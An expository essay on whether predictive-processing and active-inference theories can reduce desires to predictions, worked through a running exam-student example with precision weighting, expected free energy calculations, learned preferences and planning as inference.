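When the receptors report 30 degrees, the brain could simply give up its prediction of 90. Whether it does so depends on *precision*, which measures how reliable the brain takes a prediction or a signal to be. Mathematically, precision is 1 divided by the variance, so a prediction that allows for a wide spread of outcomes has low precision. If the prediction and the evidence both follow bell-shaped distributions, the best combined estimate is

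(precision of prediction × predicted value + precision of evidence × observed value) ÷ (sum of the two precisions)

If the prediction of 90 degrees and the evidence of 30 degrees were equally precise, the brain would estimate that the elbow was at 60 degrees. If the prediction were nine times as precise as the evidence, the estimate would be (9 × 90 + 1 × 30) ÷ 10 = 84 degrees. The prediction would barely change, and most of the error would remain for the reflex to remove. So to start a movement, the brain has to give less weight to the evidence that the arm has not moved yet.

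The estimate depends only on the ratio of the prediction's precision to the evidence's, so giving more weight to the prediction means giving less to the evidence against it. Yon, Heyes and Press call precision "zero-sum" for this reason in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*.

### From movements to desires

The strong version of the proposal extends this account from movements to everything an agent wants. Yon and colleagues quote a 2015 paper in which Thomas FitzGerald, Raymond Dolan and Karl Friston describe desired outcomes as those "that an agent believes, a priori, it will obtain". On this view, a hungry rat predicts that it will not stay hungry, so it predicts that it will press a lever, and this second prediction causes it to press the lever.

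The proposal is attractive partly because it replaces two kinds of state with one. The same mathematics can also describe bacteria and trees, which adjust to their surroundings without having anything we would ordinarily call a desire. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, add that the theory can explain where goals come from. Saying that people give to charity because they want to be charitable is not very informative. A theory of how people acquire predictions might explain more.

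The exam example shows the drawback of this simplification. Suppose the pass mark is 50 and the student's practice papers suggest she will get 40 if she studies, with a standard deviation of 12. On that evidence, her chance of passing is 0.20. Now suppose her goal of passing is a prediction that she will get 60, and her brain combines this prediction with the evidence in the standard way.

| Precision of the prediction, compared with the evidence | Combined estimate of her mark | Implied chance of passing |
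|---|---|---|
| One-ninth | 42 | 0.24 |
| Equal | 50 | 0.50 |
| Nine times | 58 | 0.98 |

In the first row, her estimate is fairly realistic, but the evidence has almost removed the prediction that was supposed to be her goal. In the last row, she keeps the goal but is nearly certain of an outcome that probably won't happen. In the middle row, she has lost half of her goal and still overestimates her chance by a factor of two and a half.

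Some supporters accept that action requires this kind of error. Junker and colleagues mention Wanja Wiese's view that action depends on "systematic misrepresentations of the environment". When someone moves an arm, the error is harmless because the prediction comes true within a second. But the student would have to misjudge her chances for months, and she would probably fail anyway. Meanwhile, she might accept a job that depends on her passing.

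### The dark room

If the brain's only aim is to reduce prediction error, it is hard to explain why people don't stay in a dark, empty room, where they could predict darkness and silence and always be right. Klein (2018) argues in *What do predictive coders want?* that this "dark room problem" is serious, and that the solutions offered within predictive theories either conflict with the evidence or require impossibly long computations.

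The usual reply is that people have optimistic predictions. Someone who predicts a full stomach will experience more and more prediction error as she gets hungry, and she can remove it only by going out to eat. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, first imagine a dark room with a thermostat and a drip supplying the right nutrients. The room would satisfy every prediction about the body, yet few people would stay. Supporters of the reply can add predictions about seeing friends and going on hikes. But Sun and Firestone object that a prediction counts as optimistic only if the person wants it to come true. An ascetic's optimistic prediction might be a day of solitary meditation, because that is what he wants. The reply therefore seems to rely on the desires that the theory was meant to replace.

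They also discuss a reply by Anil Seth and colleagues, who argue that exploring temporarily increases prediction error but improves later predictions. This explains some curiosity, but not why people replay a favourite song they know by heart, or why a dying patient finally takes the trip she has always dreamed of.

Sun and Firestone's other objection, which is closer to the exam example, is that people do not always act to fulfil their predictions. Suppose a woman going out for the evening predicts that she will drink too much, so she takes less cash and asks her friends to keep an eye on her. If predictions fulfilled themselves, hers would make her drink more, and her friends, who now predict the same thing, would encourage her. Similarly, people who expect their favourite politician to lose do not start campaigning for the opponent, and the exam student does not leave questions blank to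 fail as predicted.

Sun and Firestone consider two possible answers. The woman may not know what she really predicts, or she may predict that she will either drink too much or take steps to prevent it. They find the first answer implausible and see no principled limit on the alternatives that the second could include.

Van de Cruys and colleagues, who support the proposal, have a better answer. They argue that precise predictions about the felt position of the body have a special role in producing movement, and that the brain also learns when to act on a prediction error and when to revise the prediction. A prediction of failure could therefore stay in the model without producing any movement. This answers the objection, but it means that expecting to fail and aiming to pass affect behaviour differently. Calling both of them predictions does not explain why only one leads the agent to act.

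### The probable and the valuable

Yon and colleagues argue that an agent has to track what is probable separately from what is valuable. When a man reaches for a mug, a single state cannot represent both where his hand is and where he wants it to go. Supporters of the proposal say that the brain reduces the weight of incoming signals until the movement is complete. But when something disturbs people's hands as they reach for an object, they notice and correct the movement before it ends. Yon and colleagues allow that some levels of the brain may not distinguish beliefs from desires, but they deny that this could be true of every level.

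Their evidence from addiction is less decisive. Some people feel compelled to take a drug that they expect not to enjoy, so wanting the drug is different from expecting pleasure from it. But the strong claim is that wanting a drug is the same as predicting that one will *take* it, and an addict may well predict that. A better counterexample would be someone in a locked ward who craves a drug and is sure that she will not get it.

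A theory can also avoid such conflicts by counting more things as desires. *Born to Act*, which presents desire as a form of active inference, accepts that people with disorders of mood and motivation in some sense desire their disorders, despite the suffering. This resembles the claim that a competitor who expects to lose intends to lose. It has the same weakness, since someone who seeks treatment for depression seems to want the depression to end.

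### Klein's dilemma

Klein raised a further difficulty in *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021), building on David Lewis's view that any values can go with any credences. As Junker and colleagues set it out, the argument is roughly this:

1. A prediction can make an agent act only if contrary evidence does not revise it. Otherwise the agent could remove the error by dropping the prediction.
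2. Agents sometimes learn that a thing they have pursued is no longer worth having, and this has to change the predictions that drive them.
3. So the same predictions must resist revision and also be open to it.

Suppose a woman predicts that she drinks water when she is thirsty. Several hours of thirst without a drink are evidence against this prediction, but she has to keep it, or she would never get up to find a tap. If she then hears that the water is contaminated, she should abandon the prediction at once. The prediction could include an exception for contaminated water, but it would also need exceptions for salt water, water that belongs to somebody else, and so on. Junker and colleagues think it highly implausible that people's beliefs contain exceptions for every situation they might face. If her desires are separate from her beliefs, she can start to prefer bottled drinks without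 changing her other beliefs.

If the student's goal is a prediction that she will pass the exam, she must keep that prediction after bad practice marks but should lose it when she learns that the qualification has become worthless. Yet only the practice marks are direct evidence about whether she will pass. A supporter could say that the news makes a pass less likely because she will stop studying. But she will stop only because she no longer wants to pass, and the prediction was supposed to explain her wanting to pass.

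A more promising reply is that drinking water and passing exams are usually means to other things. The thirsty woman still predicts that she will quench her thirst and stay healthy, but she has learned that tap water will no longer do both. The student may still predict a good career but have learned that this qualification won't lead to one. Learning new facts can explain both changes. It does not so easily explain changes in what people want for its own sake, as when a devoted chess player loses interest in the game without discovering anything new about it.

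### Optimism within limits

Van de Cruys and colleagues argue that goals can be open to some revision. In their view, a state can be more like a goal or more like a belief, depending on its precision, and it can change from one to the other. For example, a child's view of herself as brilliant at maths may drive her to work at it. If she discovers that she isn't very good, she revises that view, and it becomes less like a goal and more like a belief.

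They also describe how predictions become precise. Some predictions about the body are innate. Others become precise through repeated action, as with habits, or through learning from parents and peers. People also take up goals more readily when they are reducing errors faster than they expected. In a hunger striker, a prediction based on political ideals can temporarily outweigh the prediction of a full stomach. This account partly answers Sun and Firestone, because the ascetic's upbringing could explain his predictions without reference to a prior desire.

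Van de Cruys and colleagues cite placebos as evidence that optimism can be useful. People who confidently expect relief from pain often feel some, and the effect varies when experimenters manipulate their confidence. But if people expect too much, they are soon disappointed and become less confident about future relief. Effective agents therefore have to be both optimistic and "sufficiently realistic". Van de Cruys and colleagues add that depression seems to go with greater realism and less motivation.

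This reply suits people whose confidence helps them succeed, like William James's climber, but it suits the exam student less well. She has already made the discovery that ended the child's goal, yet she keeps studying. If realism turns goals into beliefs, her goal should have disappeared too. An early simulation by Friston and colleagues, described by Junker and colleagues, does not help with such cases either. The researchers showed a simulated agent the correct sequence of actions before letting it act, so it learned to predict success in an environment where success was available.

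The proposal also needs to explain what sets the precision. If the student's prediction of passing is precise because she cares about passing, then her caring explains the precision, rather than the precision explaining her caring. Junker and colleagues warn that an explanation in which the agent adjusts precision to suit her purposes would assume the capacity for choice that it was meant to explain. Van de Cruys and colleagues list sources of precision that avoid this circularity, but their list does not yet explain why this student has a precise prediction of passing when all her evidence points to failure.

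### Clark's layered predictions

Andy Clark gave the fullest defence of the single-state view in *Beyond desire?* (2019). He argues that desires are "webs of prior 'beliefs'" that shape more specific predictions, some of which lead to action. These beliefs and predictions cover different stretches of time, so a person may have a standing expectation of staying fed, a plan for lunch and a prediction of how her hand will feel on the fridge door.

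According to Junker and colleagues, Clark treats the predictions that motivate people as *counterfactual*, meaning they represent what a person would observe if she acted in a certain way. The brain predicts that she is already in the desired state, and the resulting error drives her towards it. Such a prediction resembles a belief because it concerns the effects of an action, and a desire because it helps bring them about.

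Precision determines which predictions are active. As a person becomes hungry or enters a kitchen, predictions about eating gain precision, while others remain inactive. Clark can therefore explain why a thirsty woman goes to the tap at one time and ignores it at another. The prediction about water need not include all of Klein's exceptions, because other predictions can outweigh it.

Holton is not persuaded that the higher levels work this way. He accepts that an unconscious prediction may underlie an arm movement, but points out that people can intend to do something without predicting that they will do it. When they do predict their own actions, it is usually because they already intend them. He also objects that Clark gives no reason for equating desires with expectations, even though a desire can be strong when the expectation of success is very low.

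### Feelings, habits and grip

In *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024) agree with Clark that precise predictions can motivate people, but think he leaves out the role of feeling. They start from "first priors", a term Micah Allen and Manos Tsakiris introduced for predictions about conditions a living body has to maintain, such as a core temperature between 36.5 and 37.5°C. The brain gives any departure from these predictions high precision, and people feel many such departures as needs.

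Kiverstein and colleagues extend first priors beyond bodily needs to the habits and skills that make up a person's way of life, because bodily needs cannot explain why thrill-seekers risk their lives, or most of what students do. Someone who always has coffee in the morning predicts that she will have it today, and feels that something is wrong if she doesn't. These predictions can change, for example if she gives up coffee.

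Feelings help to set precision from moment to moment. In a model by Casper Hesp and colleagues, good feelings arise when a plan is reducing errors better than expected, and they lead the agent to rely on that plan. Bad feelings lead the agent back to old habits. Kiverstein and colleagues argue that the size of an error could not motivate anyone by itself. Suppose three people differ in how much they want ice cream. Ryan Smith and colleagues explain the difference by saying that the person who wants it most has the largest error, because she most strongly predicts eating some. Kiverstein and colleagues ask why a large error should move her if eating ice cream did not matter to her.

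In their own account, people act in response to opportunities to improve their "grip" on a situation, as a gallery visitor moves to the right distance from a painting. They don't act because they represent a particular outcome and want it. This could explain why the exam student keeps working without expecting to pass. A rise in her practice marks from 30 to 38 is an improvement and may feel like one, although 38 is still a fail. Hesp's model need not imply that she will return to old habits either, because she can be confident that her plan is working as predicted even if it gives her only a 0.20 chance of passing.

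But these explanations do not identify passing as her purpose. If she would stop revising once it made no difference to the result, then revision is not simply part of her way of life. The result must matter to her, which also explains why a higher practice mark counts as an improvement. Kiverstein and colleagues describe an agent who pursues a future outcome as one who "confidently believes" she can bring it about, but the exam student lacks that confidence.

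### Two predictions about one exam

A supporter of the layered view could describe the student as follows.

| Level | What her brain predicts | What happens to the error |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | Her hand is opening the book | A reflex removes it |
| This evening | She is at her desk at seven | She removes it by going there |
| The result | A pass has a probability of 0.20 | Evidence revises the forecast |

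The first two predictions can resist revision because she can make them true, and the third can be accurate because she does not act on it. The three predictions are consistent and together plausibly describe someone who works hard and expects to fail.

This account does not explain why she is at her desk rather than at the cinema, since a stubborn prediction of sitting in the cinema would have taken her there just as reliably. Her forecast of the result cannot explain the choice either, because it says she will probably fail, and going to the cinema would make failing even more likely. A supporter of the proposal therefore has to add a stubborn prediction that she will pass, presumably an unconscious one.

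With this addition, the theory can explain her behaviour, because a stubborn prediction can guide an agent towards an outcome she considers unlikely. Her prediction that she will pass has a 0.80 probability of being wrong if she studies and 0.95 if she does not. Studying therefore reduces the expected error, even though some will probably remain. Similarly, the heater ran at full power for a target it could not reach.

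But the comparison depends on the figures 0.80 and 0.95, which come from her accurate forecast. If the stubborn prediction raised her estimated chance of passing to nearly 1 whatever she did, studying would seem pointless, so it must leave the forecast unchanged. She then has two states about the same result, one that follows the evidence and one that guides her choices. Calling the second unconscious explains why she never asserts both, but it does not reduce them to one. A theorist may call both states predictions because both are probabilities in a model. They still differ as the detective's record differs from the shopping list, and later versions of active inference store them separately.

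## Keeping preferred outcomes apart from predicted outcomes

The exam student needs one estimate of her result based on the evidence and another to guide her choices. In 2015 Karl Friston and colleagues introduced active-inference models that choose between plans by looking ahead. These models keep the two estimates separate. Junker and colleagues argue that this change produced a second theory, although few people noticed. In the older version, which they call optimistic, an agent acts because it stubbornly predicts good outcomes. In the newer one, which they call the preference version, it compares the outcomes it predicts with those it prefers.

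### What the models store

The newer models separate hidden states, which the agent can't see directly, from observations, which give it evidence about those states. The models store three sets of numbers, called A, B and C.

| Store | What it contains | The exam student's version |
|---|---|---|
| A | The probability of each observation in each hidden state | If she has passed, the results letter will say so |
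| B | The probability of each next state, given the present state and the agent's action | She passes with probability 0.20 if she studies and 0.05 if she does not |
| C | The preferred probability of each observation | A letter saying "pass" 0.90, a letter saying "fail" 0.10 |

A and B together give the *predicted distribution*, the probabilities of the possible outcomes if she follows a certain plan. C contains the *preferred distribution*. The 0.90 in C represents how strongly she prefers passing to failing, not how likely she thinks she is to pass.

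The student can revise one store without changing the others. If a practice paper goes badly, the 0.20 in B might fall to 0.10 while C stays the same. If she loses interest in the qualification, C can change without affecting her forecast.

### Scoring a plan

The agent gives each plan a score called its *expected free energy*, and lower scores are better. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

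G(π) = D_KL[Q(o | π) ‖ P(o | C)] + E[H[P(o | s)]]

The first term is the *risk* of the plan and the second is its *ambiguity*. The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is a plan, s is a hidden state and o is an observation.
- Q(o | π) is the predicted distribution of observations under the plan.
- P(o | C) is the preferred distribution.
- P(o | s) is the probability of an observation in a given hidden state, which comes from A.
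- H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is −Σ p × ln p, where p is the probability of each outcome and ln is the natural logarithm, and it equals 0 when one outcome is certain.
- E is an average over the hidden states that the plan might lead to, with each state weighted by its probability under the plan.
- D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another.

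Written out, the risk is

Σ Q(o | π) × ln[Q(o | π) / P(o | C)]

It is 0 when the predicted and preferred distributions are identical, and otherwise positive.

Suppose that the results letter is never wrong, so that ambiguity is 0, and ignore the effort of studying. The student's two scores are then

study: 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.90) + 0.80 × ln(0.80/0.10) ≈ 1.36

don't study: 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.90) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.10) ≈ 1.99

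Studying has the lower score, so she studies even though she predicts that she will fail. The calculation doesn't require her to overestimate her chances. If the bad practice paper lowered her chance of passing with study to 0.10, the score for studying would rise to 1.76, and she would still study.

In some models, the agent always takes the plan with the lowest score. In others, it chooses at random, giving each plan a probability proportional to e^(−G/β), so plans with lower scores are more likely. A smaller β makes the agent more likely to take the plan with the lowest score. The student would study with a probability of about 0.65 if β were 1, and 0.998 if β were 0.1.

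If she believed that passing was impossible, both plans would score 2.30. C would still favour a pass, but that would give her no reason to choose one plan over the other. So C can represent a mere wish as well as a goal. It can't easily represent an absolute demand, because if the preferred probability of failing were exactly 0, every plan with any chance of failure would have infinite risk, and she could not rank those plans.

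### Turning down a certain pass

Minimising risk and maximising expected utility can favour different plans. Suppose the student could choose between a plan that gives her a 0.90 chance of passing and one that guarantees a pass. The first plan matches her preferred distribution, so its risk is 0. The guaranteed pass has a risk of ln(1/0.90), or about 0.105. To minimise risk, she would turn down the guaranteed pass and accept a one-in-ten chance of failing.

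Sajid and colleagues explain that a reward-maximising agent tries to spend all its time in the best state. An active-inference agent instead tries to bring about outcomes in proportion to their preferred probabilities.

To compare the two rules, one can treat the logarithm of an outcome's preferred probability as its utility:

U(o) = ln P(o | C)

A pass then has a utility of ln 0.90 ≈ −0.105 and a fail has ln 0.10 ≈ −2.303. Going the other way, one raises e to the power of each utility and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. Some algebra then gives

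risk = −(expected utility) − (entropy of the predicted outcomes)

| Plan | Chance of passing | Expected utility | Entropy | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't study | 0.05 | −2.19 | 0.20 | 1.99 |
| Study | 0.20 | −1.86 | 0.50 | 1.36 |
| Hypothetical good plan | 0.90 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Guaranteed pass | 1 | −0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |

Expected utility is highest for the guaranteed pass, but risk is lowest for the third plan because risk also falls as uncertainty about the result rises. This makes more sense in another version of the formula, in which expected free energy is minus the sum of expected utility and the information that the agent expects to gain about hidden states. The student learns something from a reliable letter when the result is in doubt, but not when a pass is guaranteed.

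The two rules therefore agree whenever every plan offers the same amount of information, including none. Suppose the student knows exactly how well prepared she will be, and the examiner then decides who passes by a lottery weighted by preparation. If her preparation is the only hidden state in her model, she learns nothing new about it from the letter. Ambiguity now adds the entropy back to each score. The third plan scores 0.33 and the guaranteed pass 0.11, so she takes the guarantee. Her forecasts and preferences are the same as before. The modeller has only moved the uncertainty from B to A, and it is hard to believe that this should decide whether a sensible person accepts a certain pass.

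Strong preferences make the problem very small in practice. Sajid and colleagues tested agents in FrozenLake, a standard test environment, on a nine-square grid with a prize on one square and a hole in another. They gave the prize a utility of 4 and the hole −4, so the preferred odds of prize to hole were e⁸, or about 3,000 to 1. At those odds, a guaranteed success has a risk of about 0.0003.

In a further test, Sajid and colleagues converted the same rewards into preferences for the active-inference agents and gave the rewards directly to agents that used Bayesian reinforcement learning. With a reward of 100 for the prize and −100 for the hole, the average scores were 99.5 and 99.8 out of a possible 100. The researchers acknowledge that the scores were close partly because the environment was simple.

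The scale of the utilities matters more here than in ordinary decision theory. Adding 10 to every utility changes nothing under either rule. Doubling every utility also makes no difference to someone who maximises expected utility, but it would change the student's preferred odds of passing from 9:1 to 81:1, raising her ideal chance from 0.90 to about 0.988. A modeller who uses the usual values of 100 for a pass and 0 for a fail therefore also has to decide how sharp the student's preferences should be.

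Indifference is also harder to represent than it seems. If C gives a pass and a fail 0.50 each, studying has a risk of 0.19 and not studying 0.49, so a student who did not care about the result would study just to make it less predictable. *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) instead treats having no preference about something as preferring whatever one predicts. This makes the risk 0 for every plan and removes that motive, but only by replacing the preference with a copy of the prediction.

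### Whether these agents have desires

Junker and colleagues argue that the preference version gives agents desires in the traditional sense. Their argument is roughly as follows:

1. An agent chooses a plan by comparing where it would probably lead with the outcomes in C.
2. When the agent learns about its environment, it revises A and B but not C.
3. A state that guides choice, and that the agent does not revise when the world fails to match it, does the job of a desire.
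4. So these agents have desires as well as beliefs.

They illustrate this with an agent whose C favours seeing red over seeing blue. It explores its environment, finds only blue, and correctly learns to expect blue wherever it goes. It still prefers red, because no rule connects its preference to the evidence. The exam student's case is less extreme, since she still has some chance of getting what she wants.

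Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, reach a similar conclusion. They distinguish models of movement, which need not contain desires, from models of decisions, which contain terms for what is desired and how strongly. For the student, these would be a pass and her preferred odds of 9 to 1. They also simulate an agent that leaves a dark room for different reasons, and argue that the models can separate a drive for information from a drive for reward, which everyday talk of "wanting to leave" does not do.

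Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, apply the same division to artificial agents. They treat an agent's estimates of hidden states as its beliefs and its preferred observations as its desires, and note that it can believe it is in one state while desiring an outcome that has not happened. Their aim is "phenotyping", or identifying the features of a model that account for an agent's behaviour, as psychiatrists do with models of mental disorders. They vary the components of a simple maze-running agent and measure its *empowerment*, roughly how much its choice of action can affect what it later observes. Empowerment is separate from desire, since a student whose exam script is already with the examiner has no empowerment over her result, however strongly she wants to pass.

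The contrary reading comes from a 2022 textbook by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston, which Junker and colleagues quote. According to the textbook, an agent has an implicit prior belief that it will realise its preferences. On this view, when an agent prefers one plan to another, it just believes that it will follow that plan and meet with the results. The textbook admits that this will seem strange to anyone used to reinforcement learning, which keeps value and belief apart. (Friston is also one of the authors of the phenotyping paper, so the two readings do not divide neatly into rival camps.)

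Junker and colleagues reply that "belief" here is a technical term for any probability distribution. Whether a distribution works like an ordinary belief depends on what the agent does with it. This reply seems right about outcomes, though the textbook's claim is more plausible for plans. When a model assigns probability 0.65 to the student's studying, we can naturally read that as her expectation about what she will do. But if the 0.90 in C were also an expectation, she would expect to pass with probability 0.90 and also, according to A and B, with probability 0.20. A defender could say that 0.90 is what she expects before she considers the evidence, but C, unlike an ordinary prior belief, does not change as evidence comes in.

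Some supporters of the contrary reading appeal to the free energy principle, Friston's claim that anything that persists will appear to model and predict its surroundings. They infer that goals and rewards do not really exist. Junker and colleagues answer that the principle may only justify *describing* persisting things as if they minimised free energy. In that case, it does not determine which mechanisms those things use, and a person's could include desires.

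Some papers write P(o) for both the distribution of observations an agent prefers and the distribution its model predicts, which makes the two easier to confuse. Champion, Bowman and colleagues point out this ambiguity in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* and call the first distribution the "target" and the second the "forecast".

Champion and colleagues also prove that two seemingly harmless assumptions together force an agent's preferences to match its expectations. The assumptions are that adding preferences to a model changes neither the probability of each observation given a hidden state nor the probability of each hidden state given an observation. Under them, the agent's preferred distribution over hidden states must equal its prior expectations about those states. The student's preferred chance of passing would then have to equal her forecast. Champion and colleagues find this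 problem in an earlier paper but not in more recent treatments.

A weaker connection between preferences and beliefs remains in models that need preferences about both hidden states and observations. Suppose the college's letters are so unreliable that they say "pass" to 60% of those who passed and 40% of those who failed. Even a student who always passed would get a "pass" letter only 60% of the time, so no preference about her real result could match a preferred probability of 0.80 for the letter. As with the realism constraint in logical models, what the agent may prefer depends on what it believes. But the restriction here comes from the unreliable letters. With reliable letters, she may prefer any distribution, however unlikely she is to pass.

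The newer models are less clear about intentions. Junker and colleagues consider treating an intention as the plan the agent selects. The student would then intend to study but only *prefer* to pass, which is close to Harman's view that people who doubt their success intend only to try. Philosophers who think intentions are more than combinations of beliefs and desires would reject this account.

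### Setting the preferences

In most of these models, the designer sets C in advance. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, tested how much that choice matters. Their agents started in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid and had to reach the bottom right, without knowing at first how their actions would move them. Of the 256 possible sequences of four moves, only 6 succeed.

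Each agent had either a *hard* goal, which puts almost all the preferred probability on one square, or a *soft* goal, which spreads it over several squares according to their distance from the target. Some agents also had *goal shaping*, which used a separate preferred distribution for each step to mark out a route, while others had only the final goal. The researchers trained ten agents of each of the four kinds for 200 episodes.

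With hard goals and shaping, all ten agents succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards. With soft goals and shaping, the agents took longer to learn, and some still failed occasionally after the main learning phase. Without shaping, both kinds of agent learned more slowly and did much worse for a while around episode 50. They then recovered, and at least 60% of them succeeded in most of the remaining episodes. The soft-goal agents without shaping spent 15% of their time on the final square and the hard-goal agents 14.2%, a slight advantage that may mean little with so few agents.

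A preference can affect what an agent comes to believe. The most successful agents learned the least about how their actions affected their position, because they kept repeating one route. The agents without shaping eventually discovered all six routes, and Torresan and colleagues suggest they might cope better if something blocked one of them.

*Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) describes a similar effect in simulated agents that have to meet bodily needs. Preferences play no part in the agents' learning rule, but an agent committed to relieving one need experiences a narrower range of bodily states and so learns less about the others. Like the results from the grid, this qualifies the claim that such agents update beliefs and preferences independently. C affects which evidence the agent meets, though not how the agent responds to a given piece of evidence. Similarly, a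 student who studies because she wants to pass will learn more about how studying helps her than one who never studies.

The same paper also warns about inferring desires from behaviour. Increasing the precision of bodily signals can keep an agent alive just as well as changing its preferences can. An observer who knew only that the agent had survived could not tell which had happened.

### Learning what to prefer

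Sajid and colleagues also let agents learn C from experience. Each agent keeps a count for every kind of outcome, starting at 1, and adds to the count whenever that outcome occurs. The preferred probability of an outcome is its share of the total, so the agent comes to prefer the outcomes it encounters most often.

In FrozenLake, agents that happened to fall into the hole early on learned to prefer holes, and those that found the prize learned to prefer prizes. In one set of trials, an agent that was also learning about its environment went straight to the hole after five attempts. Sajid and colleagues think an agent succeeds if it settles into a consistent pattern of behaviour that it can maintain, even if the game's designer would have wanted something else, so they do not regard this as a malfunction.

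The exam student would do badly under this rule. Suppose she starts with a count of 1 for passing and 1 for failing, and then fails ten exams in a row. Her preferred probability of passing is now 1/12, or about 0.08. If her chances of passing are still 0.20 with study and 0.05 without, studying has a risk of 0.066 and not studying 0.008. Under the rule she should now stop studying, because 0.05 is closer than 0.20 to her preferred probability. With her original C, she would have kept studying.

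Junker and colleagues make a similar objection with a story about an agent in an Italian village with one restaurant. The agent orders at random and keeps a tally. It happens to choose spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, concludes that it must like spaghetti, and eats it for the rest of its life. People do find out what they like by trying things, sometimes after a single bite, but usually because one dish tastes better than another, which a tally of past meals doesn't record.

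Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) developed the method further in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*. Their agents first learned a model of their environment, then formed preferences during a series of short episodes without any reward. In a stable environment, the agents acquired precise preferences and kept to a small area. When the researchers repeatedly rearranged the environment, the agents' preferences remained uncertain and they kept exploring. The researchers present this as a useful balance between exploration and preference satisfaction for agents whose designers cannot specify a reward. They also acknowledge that learned preferences may conflict with an agent's objective goals, and give kleptomania as an example.

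The method may be a reasonable model of habits and some acquired tastes, but as a general account of desire it brings back the problem that separate stores were supposed to solve. According to Junker and colleagues, an agent's preferences and beliefs will converge if it revises both by the same rule and from the same evidence. The agent in the restaurant ends up both wanting and expecting spaghetti every evening. To avoid this, the theory needs a different rule for learning what is worth wanting, such as one based on the reward signals used in reinforcement learning. It would then no longer explain everything in terms of prediction.

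Under the shared rule, an agent's preferences could still differ from its expectations for a time. If the hole in FrozenLake froze over, an agent that had counted many past falls might soon learn that it could no longer fall in, yet keep preferring holes until enough new outcomes outweighed the old ones. The exam student, by contrast, can keep wanting to pass however many times she fails.

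## Planning by assuming success

Active-inference agents predict the likely outcomes of each plan. An agent can also plan backwards, by supposing that it has reached its goal and asking which action probably led there. Researchers call this *planning as inference*, because the agent chooses an action by inferring the cause of an assumed outcome. *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) quotes a summary by Millidge and colleagues that describes active inference itself this way.

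### Reasoning back from a pass

The exam student supposes that she has passed and asks how likely it is that she studied. Bayes' theorem gives the answer:

P(study | pass) = P(pass | study) × P(study) / P(pass)

Suppose she has no leaning either way beforehand, so each action starts with a probability of 0.50. Her overall chance of passing is then 0.50 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.125, and

P(study | pass) = (0.20 × 0.50) / 0.125 = 0.80

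To see why, imagine 1,000 students like her, half of whom study. Of the 500 who study, 100 pass, compared with 25 of the 500 who don't. So 100 of the 125 students who passed had studied, and she should study too.

With equal starting probabilities, only the ratio of the two chances matters, here 4 to 1. If her chances were 0.0002 and 0.00005, the answer would still be 0.80. The method can therefore guide someone towards an outcome she thinks extremely unlikely. It gives no answer if she thinks the outcome impossible, because P(pass) is then 0 and the formula divides by it. It also leaves out the effort of studying, which the expected-utility rule would count. That effort would not be worth making to raise her chance of passing by 0.00015.

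The starting probabilities can change the advice. If she based them on a record of studying one evening in ten, the probability that she had studied, given a pass, would be 0.02/0.065, or about 0.31. Most of her passes would come from evenings off because she takes so many. In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) assumes equal starting probabilities and adds that a modeller can represent any others by adjusting the rewards.

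### Assuming a pass and expecting one

This calculation does not raise the student's credence in passing. The 0.80 is a conditional probability that follows from credences she already had. If she now studies with probability 0.80, her chance of passing is 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.17. If she takes the more probable action, which is studying, her chance is 0.20, so she expects to fail in both cases.

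She can also repeat the calculation, using each answer as the next starting probability. The probability of studying goes from 0.50 to 0.80, then 0.94, then 0.98. It approaches 1, while her chance of passing never exceeds 0.20.

The calculation uses her realistic estimates of 0.20 and 0.05. In planning as inference, an agent can therefore assume success when choosing actions without being optimistic.

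### A gamble that looks like a sure thing

Now suppose an agent has two options. One pays 5 for certain. The other pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, so its expected value is 1. The agent would like to get 10, so it assumes a payoff of 10 and asks which option it probably took:

P(gamble | 10) = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1

The method selects the gamble, which is worth a fifth as much as the alternative. Its use of Bayes' theorem is correct, since anyone who received 10 must have gambled, but it is a mistake to treat that inference as advice. Every gamble that paid 10 was a winning one, so assuming a payoff of 10 replaces a 0.1 chance of winning with certainty. The calculation treats winning as part of the plan, although the agent can choose only whether to gamble.

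The exam student also assumes good luck, but the assumption does her no harm because, apart from effort, she cares only about passing. She therefore values each action in proportion to its chance of producing a pass. In the gamble, payoffs other than 10 are also worth having. Gambling would be right if only 10 had any value, as it does for the man who needs his full fare home.

One remedy is to choose a better definition of success. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) rescales payoffs to run from 0 to 1 and counts each result as a success with a probability equal to its payoff. The sure option then succeeds with probability 0.5 and the gamble with probability 0.1. Given a success, the probability that the agent took the sure option is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. This definition is close to treating utility as the chance of meeting an uncertain target.

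Russo proves that an agent never lowers its chance of success by conditioning on success in this way. The proportional gain depends on how much the actions differ in their chances of success. The exam student's chance rises by 36%, from 0.125 to 0.17, because studying makes a large difference. Russo's own example has two options with success rates of 0.495 and 0.505. An agent that starts by choosing between them at random improves only from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1% of the possible gain.

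### Holding the world's probabilities fixed

To account for payoffs of different sizes, Levine's version instead adds an imaginary event called "optimality" and assumes that it has happened. The probability of this event given a result with reward r is proportional to e^r, so better results count for much more. The sure payment gets a weight of e⁵, or about 148. The gamble gets 0.1 × e¹⁰ + 0.9 × e⁰, or about 2,204, almost all of which comes from the unlikely win.

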